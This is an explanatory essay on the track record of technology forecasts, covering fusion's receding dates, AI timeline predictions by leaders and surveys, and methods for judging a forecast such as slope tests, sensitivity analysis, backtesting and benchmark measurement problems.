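### Marketing, or merely late?

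Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* gives the cynical explanation for such dates. A few years is soon enough to excite people but far enough away that most will have forgotten the promise by then, so the leader can make it again. When the article appeared in early 2025, leaders had been promising great advances within a few years since ChatGPT's release, and AI still made up facts and miscounted the letters in words.

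Company leaders have a motive to exaggerate, since they raise enormous sums from people who believe them, but that doesn't show that a particular forecast is wrong. If the dates were only marketing, the promised abilities should keep failing to arrive. That describes Musk's forecasts well, but OpenAI predicted discoveries years later than they came, and Amodei's forecast about code came true at his own company within a year. METR also concluded that a risk report Anthropic published in August 2026, three months before it sold shares to the public, understated how much its research was speeding up, whereas a company interested only in hype would have overstated it.

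Todd suggests reading a leader's "six months" as six to eighteen months. Amodei's forecast, which took ten months, fits that range, and so does the research intern forecast, which was met on schedule. By contrast, most of the graded predictions for 2025 on Jessicata's list were too optimistic about AI. But most of those came from people who were not company leaders, and people who expect dramatic progress within a year are more likely than others to say so.

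Todd's rule also comes from forecasts about the near future, and it is easy to satisfy because the top of its range is three times the bottom. In January 2025, Amodei expected AI to be better than people at almost everything within two or three years. The rule stretches that to two to nine years, or early 2027 to early 2034, and many people who accuse him of hype would accept a date in that range.

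## Why breakthroughs are so often said to be a decade away

Just as AI researchers expect a breakthrough in about ten years, others have said the same of flying cars, cancer drugs and nuclear fusion, sometimes for decades. Such forecasts can still be useful, because some of these breakthroughs arrived on time or early, and a forecaster can have good reasons for giving the same answer year after year.

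### Eighty-one forecasts

Slate's *When Is That Breakthrough Technology Coming?* (2017) lists 81 predictions from the previous thirty years that something would happen in "five to 10 years". The list is a little loose, since it includes Sergey Brin's 2012 promise of driverless cars in less than five years. Most of the deadlines have now passed, and the table grades seven forecasts whose results are fairly clear.

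| Made | Expected in five to ten years | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Instant film downloads to a TV or PC | Netflix began streaming in January 2007, just in time |
| 1998 | All grocery orders made online | Online orders were still about 2% of sales in 2015 |
| 2006 | Approved drugs, similar to resveratrol, to prevent diseases of old age | None by 2016 |
| 2007 | Plug-in hybrid cars in showrooms | On sale in the US from December 2010 |
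| 2013 | A norovirus vaccine, "probably closer to 10" | None on the market by 2023 |
| 2014 | Virtual reality commonplace | Headsets on sale, but most people had none in 2024 |
| 2017 | AI beats a top StarCraft professional | AlphaStar beat two professionals in December 2018 |

Of the seven predicted breakthroughs, two came early, one came just in time and four missed their deadlines. The proportions mean little, because Slate chose its forecasts for their wording and these seven are only the ones that are easy to grade. But the forecasts clearly erred in both directions.

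Dave Churchill, the computer scientist who made the StarCraft forecast, suspected it might be too cautious. He pointed out that a month before AlphaGo appeared, most Go experts would also have said five to ten years. AlphaStar's first wins came 19 months after he spoke.

### Fusion

Fusion power, which would generate electricity by joining light atoms as the sun does, has the worst reputation of any technology for predicted dates that keep moving back. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha told a conference in Geneva that fusion would provide useful electricity by 1975. TIME's *The Atomic Future* (1955) reports that some scientists thought this very optimistic, but Bhabha insisted that he was being conservative. According to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, a reporter at the next conference, a couple of years later, asked him how long it would take now, and he answered "Twenty minus two".

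American plans were no better. IFP's *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024) says that Lyman Spitzer, who started fusion research at Princeton in 1951, planned to have what amounted to a prototype power reactor within a decade. In 1976, researchers drew up schedules for a demonstration plant between 1990 and 2005, depending on government spending. A 1980 law called for one by 2000, but the government never provided the money.

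Peter Turchi, who has worked on fusion for sixty years, recalls in *Fusion power's future* (Turchi, 2022) that the predicted wait for a reactor grew as research continued. The reactor was said to be ten years away when the research programmes were ten years old, twenty years away after twenty years, and thirty years away after thirty.

In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) tested the joke that fusion is always 30 years away against 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 that mentioned how far off it was. The typical predicted wait was 19.3 years three decades ago, 28.3 years two decades ago, 27.8 years one decade ago and 17.8 years at the end of the period, so they declared the joke "proven wrong, technically speaking".

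That conclusion is less reliable than it sounds, because about a dozen of the 45 entries are versions of the joke. Takeda and colleagues recorded a fifty-year forecast for an author who wrote that fusion had been fifty years away since he was a boy, and another for a book that set out to dispel the notion that fusion is always fifty years away. They argue that people who repeat the joke probably share the sentiment, but these people are mocking the forecast, so their remarks shouldn't be counted as forecasts.

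People still predict fusion power within a decade. In May 2026, the head of a fusion start-up told Gizmodo, for its article *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?*, that within ten years there would likely be a reactor that produces more energy than all its equipment uses.

### Karpathy's decade and Platt's law

The best-known recent "decade away" forecast in AI came from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, titled *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he objected to talk of a "year of agents". He defined an agent as something you would hire in place of an employee or an intern, and said that current ones "just don't work". He said that, among other problems, they couldn't remember what they were told or use a computer properly, and he thought fixing all this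 would take about ten years.

Patel asked Karpathy why he had chosen a decade rather than one year or fifty. Karpathy answered that he had spent about 15 years watching people make predictions. He said the problems seemed solvable but difficult, and "it just feels like a decade to me".

He soon changed his mind about what agents could do. In November 2025 he wrote about 80% of his code by hand, and in December agents wrote about 80% of it, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026). He joined Anthropic in May 2026, as The Decoder's *Prominent AI researcher Andrej Karpathy picks Anthropic over former home OpenAI* reports. By October he was saying that AI could do in weeks what had taken some of the industry's most experienced people years, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*. His change of mind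 suggests that a feeling based on 15 years of experience can go out of date in two months, but it doesn't refute his forecast, which isn't due until about 2035 and was partly about abilities such as lasting memory.

Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, holds that any forecast will put human-level AI thirty years after the forecast is made. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge mentioned it in a 1993 speech in which he predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and *Biological Anchors* suggests that he may have been joking. Moravec's 1988 forecast looked 22 years ahead, and Cotra's 2020 calculation looked 32 years ahead. Yudkowsky used the law to argue against Cotra's report.

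In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky (2021) objected that the law fits the record poorly and that the trend in past forecasts would have pointed to more than thirty years. His own median was forty years, while some people who had used the same report expected AI within fifteen. Another researcher, Matthew Barnett, looked at much the same data and thought the law held up well for a half-joking claim. Karnofsky also argued that if AI arrives by around the middle of this century, "a few decades" was a good answer for most of the time people were giving it.

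Breakthroughs have also surprised people by coming early. MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* recounts that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. The two of them flew in 1903. Wright told the story himself in a 1908 speech and said he had distrusted his own predictions ever since. He had just finished a disappointing season of gliding, which seemed to show that flight was far off, but it led the brothers to collect their own wing data, which was a step towards flying. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine", and the first nuclear reactor ran nine years later.

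### Testing the explanations

According to Slate, people say "five to 10 years" because it is a safe forecast, near enough to interest others and far enough off that almost nobody will check it. Axios gave the same explanation for the dates AI company leaders predict.

If self-interest were the main reason, people with nothing to gain should give different dates, and often they don't. Churchill wasn't raising money for a StarCraft program, and Karpathy chose a decade to dampen expectations. In October 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a well-known sceptic, said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade". He noted that this was no different from Sam Altman's "several thousand days", but added that it could take much longer.

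In medicine, five to ten years may be how long the work takes. One researcher on Slate's list, who was developing tiny surgical robots, said that animal testing and the move to clinical trials could take that long. Exaggeration is a better explanation for fusion forecasts than for medical ones. According to Takeda and colleagues, three out of four fusion companies expect to generate power in the 2030s, while the British government is aiming for 2040. But optimists are also more likely to start fusion companies, so the gap doesn't prove that the companies are exaggerating.

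The Maes-Garreau law attributes such predictions to a more personal motive, the forecaster's hope of living to see the breakthrough, but the collected AI forecasts gave this explanation little support.

#### The planning fallacy

Psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's habit of underestimating how long their own projects will take. People imagine the steps of their plan and forget how long similar projects took. In a 1994 study, students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average but took 56.

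ITER, an international fusion reactor under construction in France, is an extreme case. When engineers completed the first design in 1997, they expected to finish the reactor in 2008, 11 years later. When construction of a smaller version began in 2006, the expected completion date was 2016, 10 years away. By 2024 it had moved to 2035, 11 years away. The National Ignition Facility, an American laser laboratory, opened seven years late at nearly twice its planned cost, and then took 13 more years to achieve ignition, its main goal.

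Bad planning does not fully explain those 13 years. A government official said in 2011 that reaching ignition might require "some science discovery", which nobody could have scheduled. Some fusion researchers instead blame a lack of money. Since the 1980s, American spending has fallen below the level of a 1976 plan often called "fusion never", which did not specifically provide for building the necessary test reactors. This is a fair defence of forecasts that stated how much money they assumed, but Bhabha's did not.

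The planning fallacy explains why forecast dates are too early, so it can't explain the forecasts of Wright, Churchill or the researchers who expected AI to need thirty years to solve a Millennium Prize problem. None of them was estimating a schedule for work they had already planned.

#### Who gets quoted

TIME wrote that Bhabha's "bold prophecy" stirred the conference's first week more than anything else. The chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission told reporters that fusion was a long-range project. People remember Bhabha's date partly because the chairman didn't give one.

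The same thing happened in AI. In a 1972 survey, 42% of researchers expected human-level AI to take more than fifty years, but writers quote Simon and Minsky. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in the collection he examined came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The apparent sixty-year record of experts repeating the same mistake comes largely from a few groups of people who knew, read or answered one another.

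#### Invention and mass use

Slate pointed out that many forecasters confuse inventing a device with everybody owning one. Virtual reality headsets were in the shops by 2017, but they cost around $360. A forecast that meant only the invention was right, but a reader who took it to mean mass use will remember it as a failure.

The difference is large for fusion. In the publications that Takeda and colleagues collected, the expected wait peaked at 29 years for the first plant to supply a grid and at 53 years for a commercial one. The start-up head who said in 2026 that fusion was ten years away was talking about a reactor that produces more energy than it uses, and he expected large-scale deployment to follow later.

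#### Forgetting what arrived

According to Turchi, people used to joke that electric rocket engines were always thirty years away, just as they do about fusion. Hundreds of spacecraft now use these engines, and people no longer tell the joke. MIRI lists abilities that AI once lacked and that researchers cited when arguing that advanced AI was far off, including recognising images, translating and playing Go. AI can now do all of these, so researchers no longer cite them.

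The record of ten-year forecasts looks worse than it is, because the technologies that people still call a decade away are the ones that haven't arrived. A better test of their reliability would start with everything that people called ten years away in a given year, such as 2007. That list would include plug-in hybrids, which have since arrived, as well as fusion.

### When the same answer is right every year

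Suppose a breakthrough has a 10% chance of happening in any given year, regardless of how long people have been trying. The expected wait is then:

1 ÷ 0.10 = 10 years

If nothing has happened after ten years, the chance for the next year is still 10% and the expected wait is still ten years. A forecaster who says "ten years" in 2000, 2010 and 2020 has made no mistake. She won't be unusually unlucky either, since the chance of ten empty years in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. (Her median forecast is shorter than the expected wait, because a few very long waits raise the average. The chance that the breakthrough has happened passes 50% in the seventh year.)

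In reality nobody knows the yearly chance, and a long wait is evidence that it is low. Statisticians often describe an unknown rate with a gamma distribution, which has two settings. A shape of 2 and an inverse scale of 10 years mean, roughly, that the forecaster knows as much as if she had seen two similar breakthroughs in ten years. Her average estimate of the rate starts at 2 ÷ 10, or 20% a year. Her expected wait is:

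expected wait = (10 + years waited in vain) ÷ (2 − 1)

At the start, her expected wait is ten years rather than five, because the rate might be much lower than 20% a year, and very low rates mean very long waits. After ten years without a breakthrough, she has seen two in twenty years instead of two in ten, so her average estimate of the rate halves and her expected wait doubles to twenty years. Her median forecast also doubles, from about four years ahead to about eight.

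This calculation matches Turchi's memory of fusion. It gives an expected wait of ten years when the research is ten years old, twenty years when it is twenty, and thirty when it is thirty. Somebody with no enthusiasm for fusion could have arrived at the same numbers just by noticing that there was still no reactor, though Turchi, who heard the briefings, blames enthusiasm.

Both calculations assume that the forecaster learns only that the breakthrough hasn't happened. Usually she can also see whether the work is advancing. Suppose the breakthrough requires five steps, one after another, and each has a 50% chance of being completed in any year. Each step takes two years on average, so the expected wait is ten years at first and six after two steps. If researchers finish two steps and still say ten years, they must have discovered new steps or found the remaining ones harder than they thought.

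Fusion researchers have done both. Spitzer assumed that the particles in a very hot gas would move independently, but in his first machines the gas churned and leaked, and researchers took years to work out why. The National Ignition Facility achieved ignition in 2022, but it fires its lasers one to three times a day. A power plant would have to fire about ten times a second, hundreds of thousands of times as often.

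The size of each improvement also matters. IFP argues that a machine that barely works will still barely work after its performance doubles. Guglielmo Marconi increased the range of radio about 370,000-fold in seven years, and the output of nuclear reactors grew 20-million-fold between 1942 and 1954. Fusion has progressed slowly by comparison, even in its good decades.

Turchi thinks electric rockets escaped the joke because engineers could build one, test it and quickly build another, while each large fusion experiment takes years and is very expensive. AI is closer to the rockets, since developers train new models every few months. An AI forecaster therefore gets much more new evidence each year than a fusion forecaster, and has less excuse for never changing the forecast.

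### A test for receding dates

To see whether forecasters think a breakthrough is getting closer, we can plot the predicted year of arrival against the year of each forecast and measure the slope of the line. If Karpathy says in 2030 that his agents will arrive in 2040, his date will have moved five years since 2025, from 2035 to 2040. That is a slope of 1, and a date that keeps moving at that rate always stays the same number of years away. If he still says 2035, the slope is 0. A slope below 0 means his predicted date is getting earlier.

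The waiting-time example with an unknown rate has a slope of 2, because the forecast date moves from year 10 to year 30 while ten years pass. When the slope is between 0 and 1, the forecast date moves later by less than a year each year, so the wait shrinks.

For fusion, a straight line through the data of Takeda and colleagues has a slope of 0.75 for a first plant and 0.57 for a commercial one. (Their text swaps the two results.) The data are too scattered for either slope to differ significantly from 1, so this measure doesn't disprove the joke. A curve fits better. Their four typical waits imply arrival in about 2011, 2030, 2040 and 2040, so the slope fell from nearly 2 to 1 and then to 0. In May 2026, however, Takeda told Gizmodo that scientists "now" believe fusion is 17.8 years away, repeating the figure from his paper. If the predicted date had stayed fixed, the wait would have fallen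 to about 14 years.

A fixed date can still be wrong. Bhabha's "twenty minus two" kept to his original date, which gives a slope of 0, but he missed by at least half a century.

The next table applies the test to AI.

| Forecaster | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good | 1962: 1978 | 1970: 1994 | 2 |
| Surveys of researchers | 1972: between 1992 and 2022 | 2016: 2061 | 0.9 to 1.6 |
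| Ray Kurzweil | 2002: 2029 | 2024: 2029 | 0 |
| AI Impacts surveys | 2016: 2061 | 2022: 2060 | −0.2 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 2020: about 2050 | 2022: about 2040 | −5 |
| AI Impacts surveys | 2022: 2060 | December 2024: 2042 | About −7 |

The complaint that human-level AI always stays the same distance away was roughly right until 2016. Over the previous 44 years, the date researchers expected it moved later about as fast as time passed, although this comparison rests on two surveys that asked different people different questions. Since 2020 the expected date has come closer very quickly. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the current range of serious opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s, with later dates coming mostly from people who expect today's methods to fail.

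A slope below 0 is stronger evidence than it may seem. If a good forecaster learns nothing new, her date should move later, because each year without the breakthrough rules out the earliest dates she had considered. For her date to move earlier, she must have seen enough progress to more than offset this effect.

But the slope measures opinion, and people can overreact to progress. Extending the line would also be a mistake. If the date forecast in the survey had kept moving closer at its 2022 to 2024 rate, it would have matched the current date at about the end of 2026, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people would be arriving now.

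## How to judge a forecast before its date arrives

A reader can check how a forecaster arrived at a date, as well as whether the forecaster's dates keep receding. Several of the checks below come from *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), the study of 95 old predictions. A spreadsheet error affected what the paper said about experts, but not its advice on judging forecasts.

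### Finding the claim and its assumptions

The reader first needs to know what would count as the forecast coming true. Kurzweil's forecast about the Turing test is fairly clear. But when Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, predicted an "Omega point" for 2040, readers had to study his paper to learn what would qualify as one.

Some forecasts contain little that can be checked. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that AI is impossible because any consistent system of formal rules that includes arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved, while people can supposedly see that the statement is true. No experiment could settle that, so Armstrong and Sotala replace it with a weaker forecast, that programmers will have trouble with advanced AI that reasons about itself. The new version is more likely to be true, but it rules out much less. A reader can also cheat when rewriting a claim,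 by weakening it until it is safe if she likes it or exaggerating it until it is absurd if she doesn't.

Lucas's argument also rests on a hidden assumption, that a computer program is a perfect logician that proves everything its rules allow. Real programs, like people, prove only some of it. People who disagree about his conclusion may actually disagree about this assumption, which is a much narrower question. In forecasts based on the brain's computing power, the hidden assumption is usually that AI needs nothing except enough computation. The search for assumptions could fill a hundred pages, so it makes sense to stop once both sides agree on what divides them.

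Sarma and colleagues reduce most disagreements about AGI forecasts to three questions: whether today's methods will lead to AGI with more computation, how fast AI will improve once it matches people, and how fast the economy will adopt it. They also suggest naming in advance the results that would change a forecast. For example, if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or does more than half of AI research, people who expect AGI to arrive late should reconsider. It is a bad sign if a forecaster can't name any such result.

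### Whether experts can be good at the task

Psychologists have found that experts tend to judge well when they make the same kind of decision repeatedly, quickly find out whether they were right, and can break the problem into parts. A weather forecaster predicts rain every day and finds out the next day whether the forecast was right, while an AI researcher may forecast human-level AI a few times in a career and never find out. Armstrong and Sotala list ten such conditions and find that forecasts of AI dates clearly meet only one, which is that everybody expects some errors.

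Forecasters can make their task easier by splitting the problem into parts, publishing predictions about intermediate steps, and practising on related questions that resolve soon. Where experts do badly, a simple formula built from the factors they consider important often outperforms them. A forecast from an explicit model therefore deserves more trust than a date given without one, although someone still had to judge which factors to include.

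This check would have failed badly in 1955. Dreyfus was closer to the truth than the Dartmouth organisers, even though they had far more relevant experience and, in the view of Armstrong and colleagues, a research plan that was broken down well into smaller parts.

Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing an outsider's forecast by imagining that its argument came from someone else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury, the investor Warren Buffett or the Unabomber. If this changes how convincing the argument seems, the reader was judging it by its author's name.

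### Changing history slightly

A forecast that extends a trend is often made without explaining what causes the trend, which makes its assumptions hard to find. Armstrong and Sotala propose imagining a small change in history, of a kind the forecaster ignores, and considering whether the trend would still have held.

One way to test a forecast based on a historical pattern is to ask whether the pattern would have held if history had gone differently. The economist Robin Hanson uses the timing of past revolutions, which he identifies as the growth of the human brain, hunting, farming and industry, to estimate when the next one is due. But the climate could have confined early humans to one region, the ancient Greeks could have started to industrialise, or Europe could have had little coal. Any of these would have changed the dates in Hanson's series. Unless such accidents matter less than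 most people think, his pattern is partly luck.

Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, does better. Armstrong and Sotala found that it seemed to depend only on a market economy and the absence of a major catastrophe. It may also have depended on people knowing about it. Sarma and colleagues report that Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because chip companies planned around it and feared falling behind. Forecasts of AGI could likewise speed its arrival by attracting money, or delay it by alarming governments.

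Imagining that history had gone differently rarely refutes a forecast. Someone who thinks coal had little to do with the industrial revolution can still accept Hanson's pattern, but has to defend that view.

### Steady work and new insight

A reader can also ask whether the goal needs only steady work (grind) or a new insight. Video games take a lot of creative effort, but they mostly need grind, so they usually come out late but not absurdly late. Armstrong and Sotala's example of a goal that needs insight was solving the Riemann hypothesis.

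In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the important points where a certain function equals zero lie on one line. If he was right, a simple formula estimates the number of primes below any given number about as accurately as possible. Armstrong and Sotala observed that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove such a conjecture. They added that the age of this one suggested a solution was probably not close.

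On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he had worked on the proof with Claude, the company's AI model, for about six weeks. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

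Forecasters had expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis to take much longer. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that the Metaculus forecast was in the 2040s in July and about 2035 a week before the proof. Five weeks before the proof, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, suggested "maybe 2050". Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Matt Schwartz did better. In December 2024 he bet at even odds on a proof by the end of 2026, and he won $200.

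Armstrong and Sotala were right that hardly anyone could predict when the proof would come. But the predicted dates were too late, and the problem's age was a poor guide. If a goal needs an insight, the forecaster should widen the range of dates in both directions, though people usually take "it needs a breakthrough" to mean that the goal is far away.

AI may also be making progress steadier on some problems that require insight. In October 2026 OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and published 372 families of results, or roughly one for every eleven problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the model used about three hours of computing per solution found. Nobody could have said which problems it would solve, but someone who knew its success rate could have predicted roughly how many. Forecasters also had some warning of one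 result, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, because Anthropic had reported in August that Claude had made a smaller advance on the Riemann zeta function, which the hypothesis is about.

Mathematicians don't yet know how much insight the Riemann proof contains. Tao had said in March that a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge says he started by combining two very different ideas, and that Claude then went far beyond him. James Maynard of Oxford told Hindustan Times that it was too early to say how much of the proof is new theory and how much relies on existing techniques. If it relies mostly on existing techniques, experts were wrong about the kind of problem it was. The 52% of researchers in the Cybernews survey who think AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough could be making the same mistake.

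Alessandro Maria Masullo may also have been close to a proof, without using AI. His draft is more than 900 pages long, but it is unfinished and he acknowledges problems with it.

### Sensitivity analysis

Many forecasts come from a calculation with several uncertain inputs. In a sensitivity analysis, the forecaster varies each input in turn over its plausible range, holding the others fixed, and sees how far the predicted date moves. The input that moves the date most is the most worth investigating.

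Metaculus' *Riemann Hypothesis*, an essay from 2021, contains a calculation simple enough to test. It assumes that mathematicians' effort on the problem had grown by 2% a year since 1859, so that the total by 2021 equalled about 50 years of work at the 2021 level. If a problem has resisted that much work, a simple rule of thumb gives an average further wait of the same length. The date of even odds comes sooner than the average:

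2021 + 50 × ln 2 ≈ 2056

The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

| Input | Value | Even odds by about |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in effort before 2021 | 1% a year | 2076 |
| | 2% a year (the essay's figure) | 2056 |
| | 5% a year | 2035 |
| Growth in effort after 2021 | None (the essay's figure) | 2056 |
| | 2% a year | 2047 |
| | Doubles every year | 2026 |

The essay ignored growth after 2021 as unimportant, but even 2% a year moves the date by nine years. The number of mathematicians was never going to double every year, but an AI developer can buy more computation. The last row proves little by itself, because it uses a growth rate chosen after the answer was known. A sensitivity analysis that varied only past growth would have missed future growth, the input that mattered most. In Cotra's model, too, the error that did the most damage was in algorithmic progress, the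 input she had thought about least.

The analyst also chooses the range for each input, and can make a forecast look solid by choosing narrow ranges. Armstrong and colleagues point out that varying the inputs tests whether a model is robust, not whether it is accurate. A model could give 2050 under every reasonable setting and still be wrong if it leaves out something important.

### Backtesting

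A forecaster backtests a method by applying it to the information available in some earlier year and checking whether it would have predicted what happened next.

The Metaculus essay has a second method that is easy to backtest. In 2021 mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium problems in 21 years. The essay estimated the yearly chance of a solution for each remaining problem as:

(1 + 1) ÷ (7 × 21 + 2) ≈ 1.3%

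This formula gave the Riemann hypothesis even odds of being solved by 2073. At that rate, about 0.4 of the six open problems should have been solved between 2021 and 2026, but at least two were, Navier–Stokes and Riemann. Someone who had used the same formula in 2010, when the number of solved problems was also one, would have got a 2.8% chance per problem per year and expected about 1.8 solutions by 2021, but there were none.

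The formula therefore predicted too many solutions in the first period and too few in the second. Chance could easily explain the first miss, since even if the 2.8% rate were correct, there would be no solutions about 16% of the time. Chance is a weaker explanation for the second miss, because a rate of 1.3% would produce two or more solutions only about 6% of the time. The formula assumes that problems are solved at a constant rate, so it couldn't account for AI.

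Backtests tend to flatter a method because its designer already knows what happened and may pick the version that would have worked. People also remember their old expectations as more accurate than they were, so Armstrong and colleagues advise going by what a forecaster wrote at the time. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) asks forecasters to publish a frozen backtest, with the procedure and scoring rule fixed beforehand.

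### When the measurements change

Fabricio Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from public data, but concluded that the data would not support such forecasts without strong extra assumptions. His audit covers 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions, up to 12 August 2026.

A forecaster who wants to know how much longer AI's time horizon gets with more training computation needs systems for which both numbers are public, and Costa found only seven. Estimates of training computation were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one released in 2026. All 35 systems with downloadable weights had estimates, but none had a time horizon from METR.

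METR also revised its time-horizon test, and seven systems have results on both versions. Among those seven, each doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, though this estimate is rough (the 95% range is 1.02 to 1.39). A doubling time of 5.5 months on the old test would therefore become about 4.6 months on the new one, even if AI kept improving at the same rate. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier, partly because of a comparison of doubling times, so a reader should check that both figures in that comparison come from the same version of the test.

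The multiple-choice benchmark MMLU has a harder successor, MMLU-Pro, with different questions and more answer options. Costa compared six systems tested on both and found that the relationship between the scores depended on which mathematical scale he used. He estimates that detecting a 10% distortion would require 23 to 31 such systems. Scores can also change with the tools a system has, the amount of computation it is allowed, or the AI model that grades its answers.

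METR's programme supplied 52 of the 71 measurements in Costa's record. If METR's tasks suit AI unusually well, all 52 would be misleading in the same direction, so they are much weaker evidence than 52 independent results.

Costa chose the systems himself, and companies have far more data than they publish. His audit also doesn't rule out simpler forecasts, such as extending the scores on one version of one test for another year, which don't require knowing the training computation. The gaps matter most for forecasts that use computation to predict ability and then use ability to predict a date for AGI.

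### What RAND found missing

Sarma and colleagues' review for RAND reaches similar conclusions about the whole field. (Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.) One problem is that AI systems may have been trained on the test questions. When researchers hid one answer option in MMLU questions, GPT-4 supplied the missing option 57% of the time.

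Developers can also have too much access to the tests. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. People who forecast FrontierMath scores were therefore predicting results on a test that one of the competitors had seen, although this access doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the answers.

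The most important criticism in RAND's review may be that so few people check the influential models. One person or team usually builds each model, and nobody has systematically tried to reproduce the results or look for coding errors, though John Crox's comparison of Davidson's model with later data is a partial exception. Errors can persist for years. Four years passed before Grace noticed the mistake in Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts, and RAND's review repeats the mistaken finding ten years after that.

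### Lists of failed predictions

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) is a website that collects forecasts from Simon and Newell onwards. It marks each one as either falsified or open and has no category for forecasts that came true, so every settled forecast on it is a failure, whatever the forecasters' real record. It also attributes to Minsky a 1970 quotation that he disowned.

Suppose people make ten forecasts that AI will do something by 2025 and ten that it won't, and half of each group turn out right. A list of missed deadlines will include only the five wrong forecasts that were too optimistic about AI, and omit the five that were too pessimistic.

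Forecasts that AI won't do something soon are seldom recorded. People often say "not any time soon" instead of giving a date, and when AI then does it, the achievement gets more attention than the failed forecast. thezvi links to a list of predictions that AI would hit a wall or miss some milestone, and that list has the opposite bias.

Picking out successes is no better. A comic story posted online in July 2026 has the Riemann hypothesis proved on 21 November 2026, the day the checkers confirmed the proof, and Gödel's theorem refuted the following February. If enough people write such stories, one of them will eventually name the right day.

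To sample forecasts fairly, a researcher chooses a source and a period before looking at any results. She might choose all the AI questions that a forecasting site opened in 2016, for example. She includes every forecast from that set, even the dull ones and those predicting that nothing would happen, but if someone repeated a forecast, she counts it only once. Ideally, the graders don't know who made each forecast.

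Forecasts whose dates have passed are not a fair sample of all forecasts. In 2026, a grader can check a 2016 forecast of human-level AI by 2025 but not one for 2060, so people who expected AI soon are overrepresented. The grader can correct for this by scoring the probability that each forecaster gave for the same year. Levermore's grading of the 2016 survey comes close to this standard because AI Impacts chose all 32 milestones before anyone knew the results.

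### Incentives

Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, so his announcement was also good publicity for his employer. Readers had reason to be suspicious, but they didn't have to rely on guesses about his motives, because independent experts could check the proof.

A forecast for 2030 can't yet be checked against the outcome. Knowing a forecaster's motives can still help the reader decide what to examine, such as whether the forecaster chose the benchmark or left "AGI" undefined. Sceptics have motives too, since someone known for saying that AI will disappoint has a reputation to protect. The people with most to gain from exaggerating are often the best informed. Their confidence alone is weak evidence, because they might express it whether or not it was justified, but any reasons and data they give deserve the same scrutiny as anyone else's.
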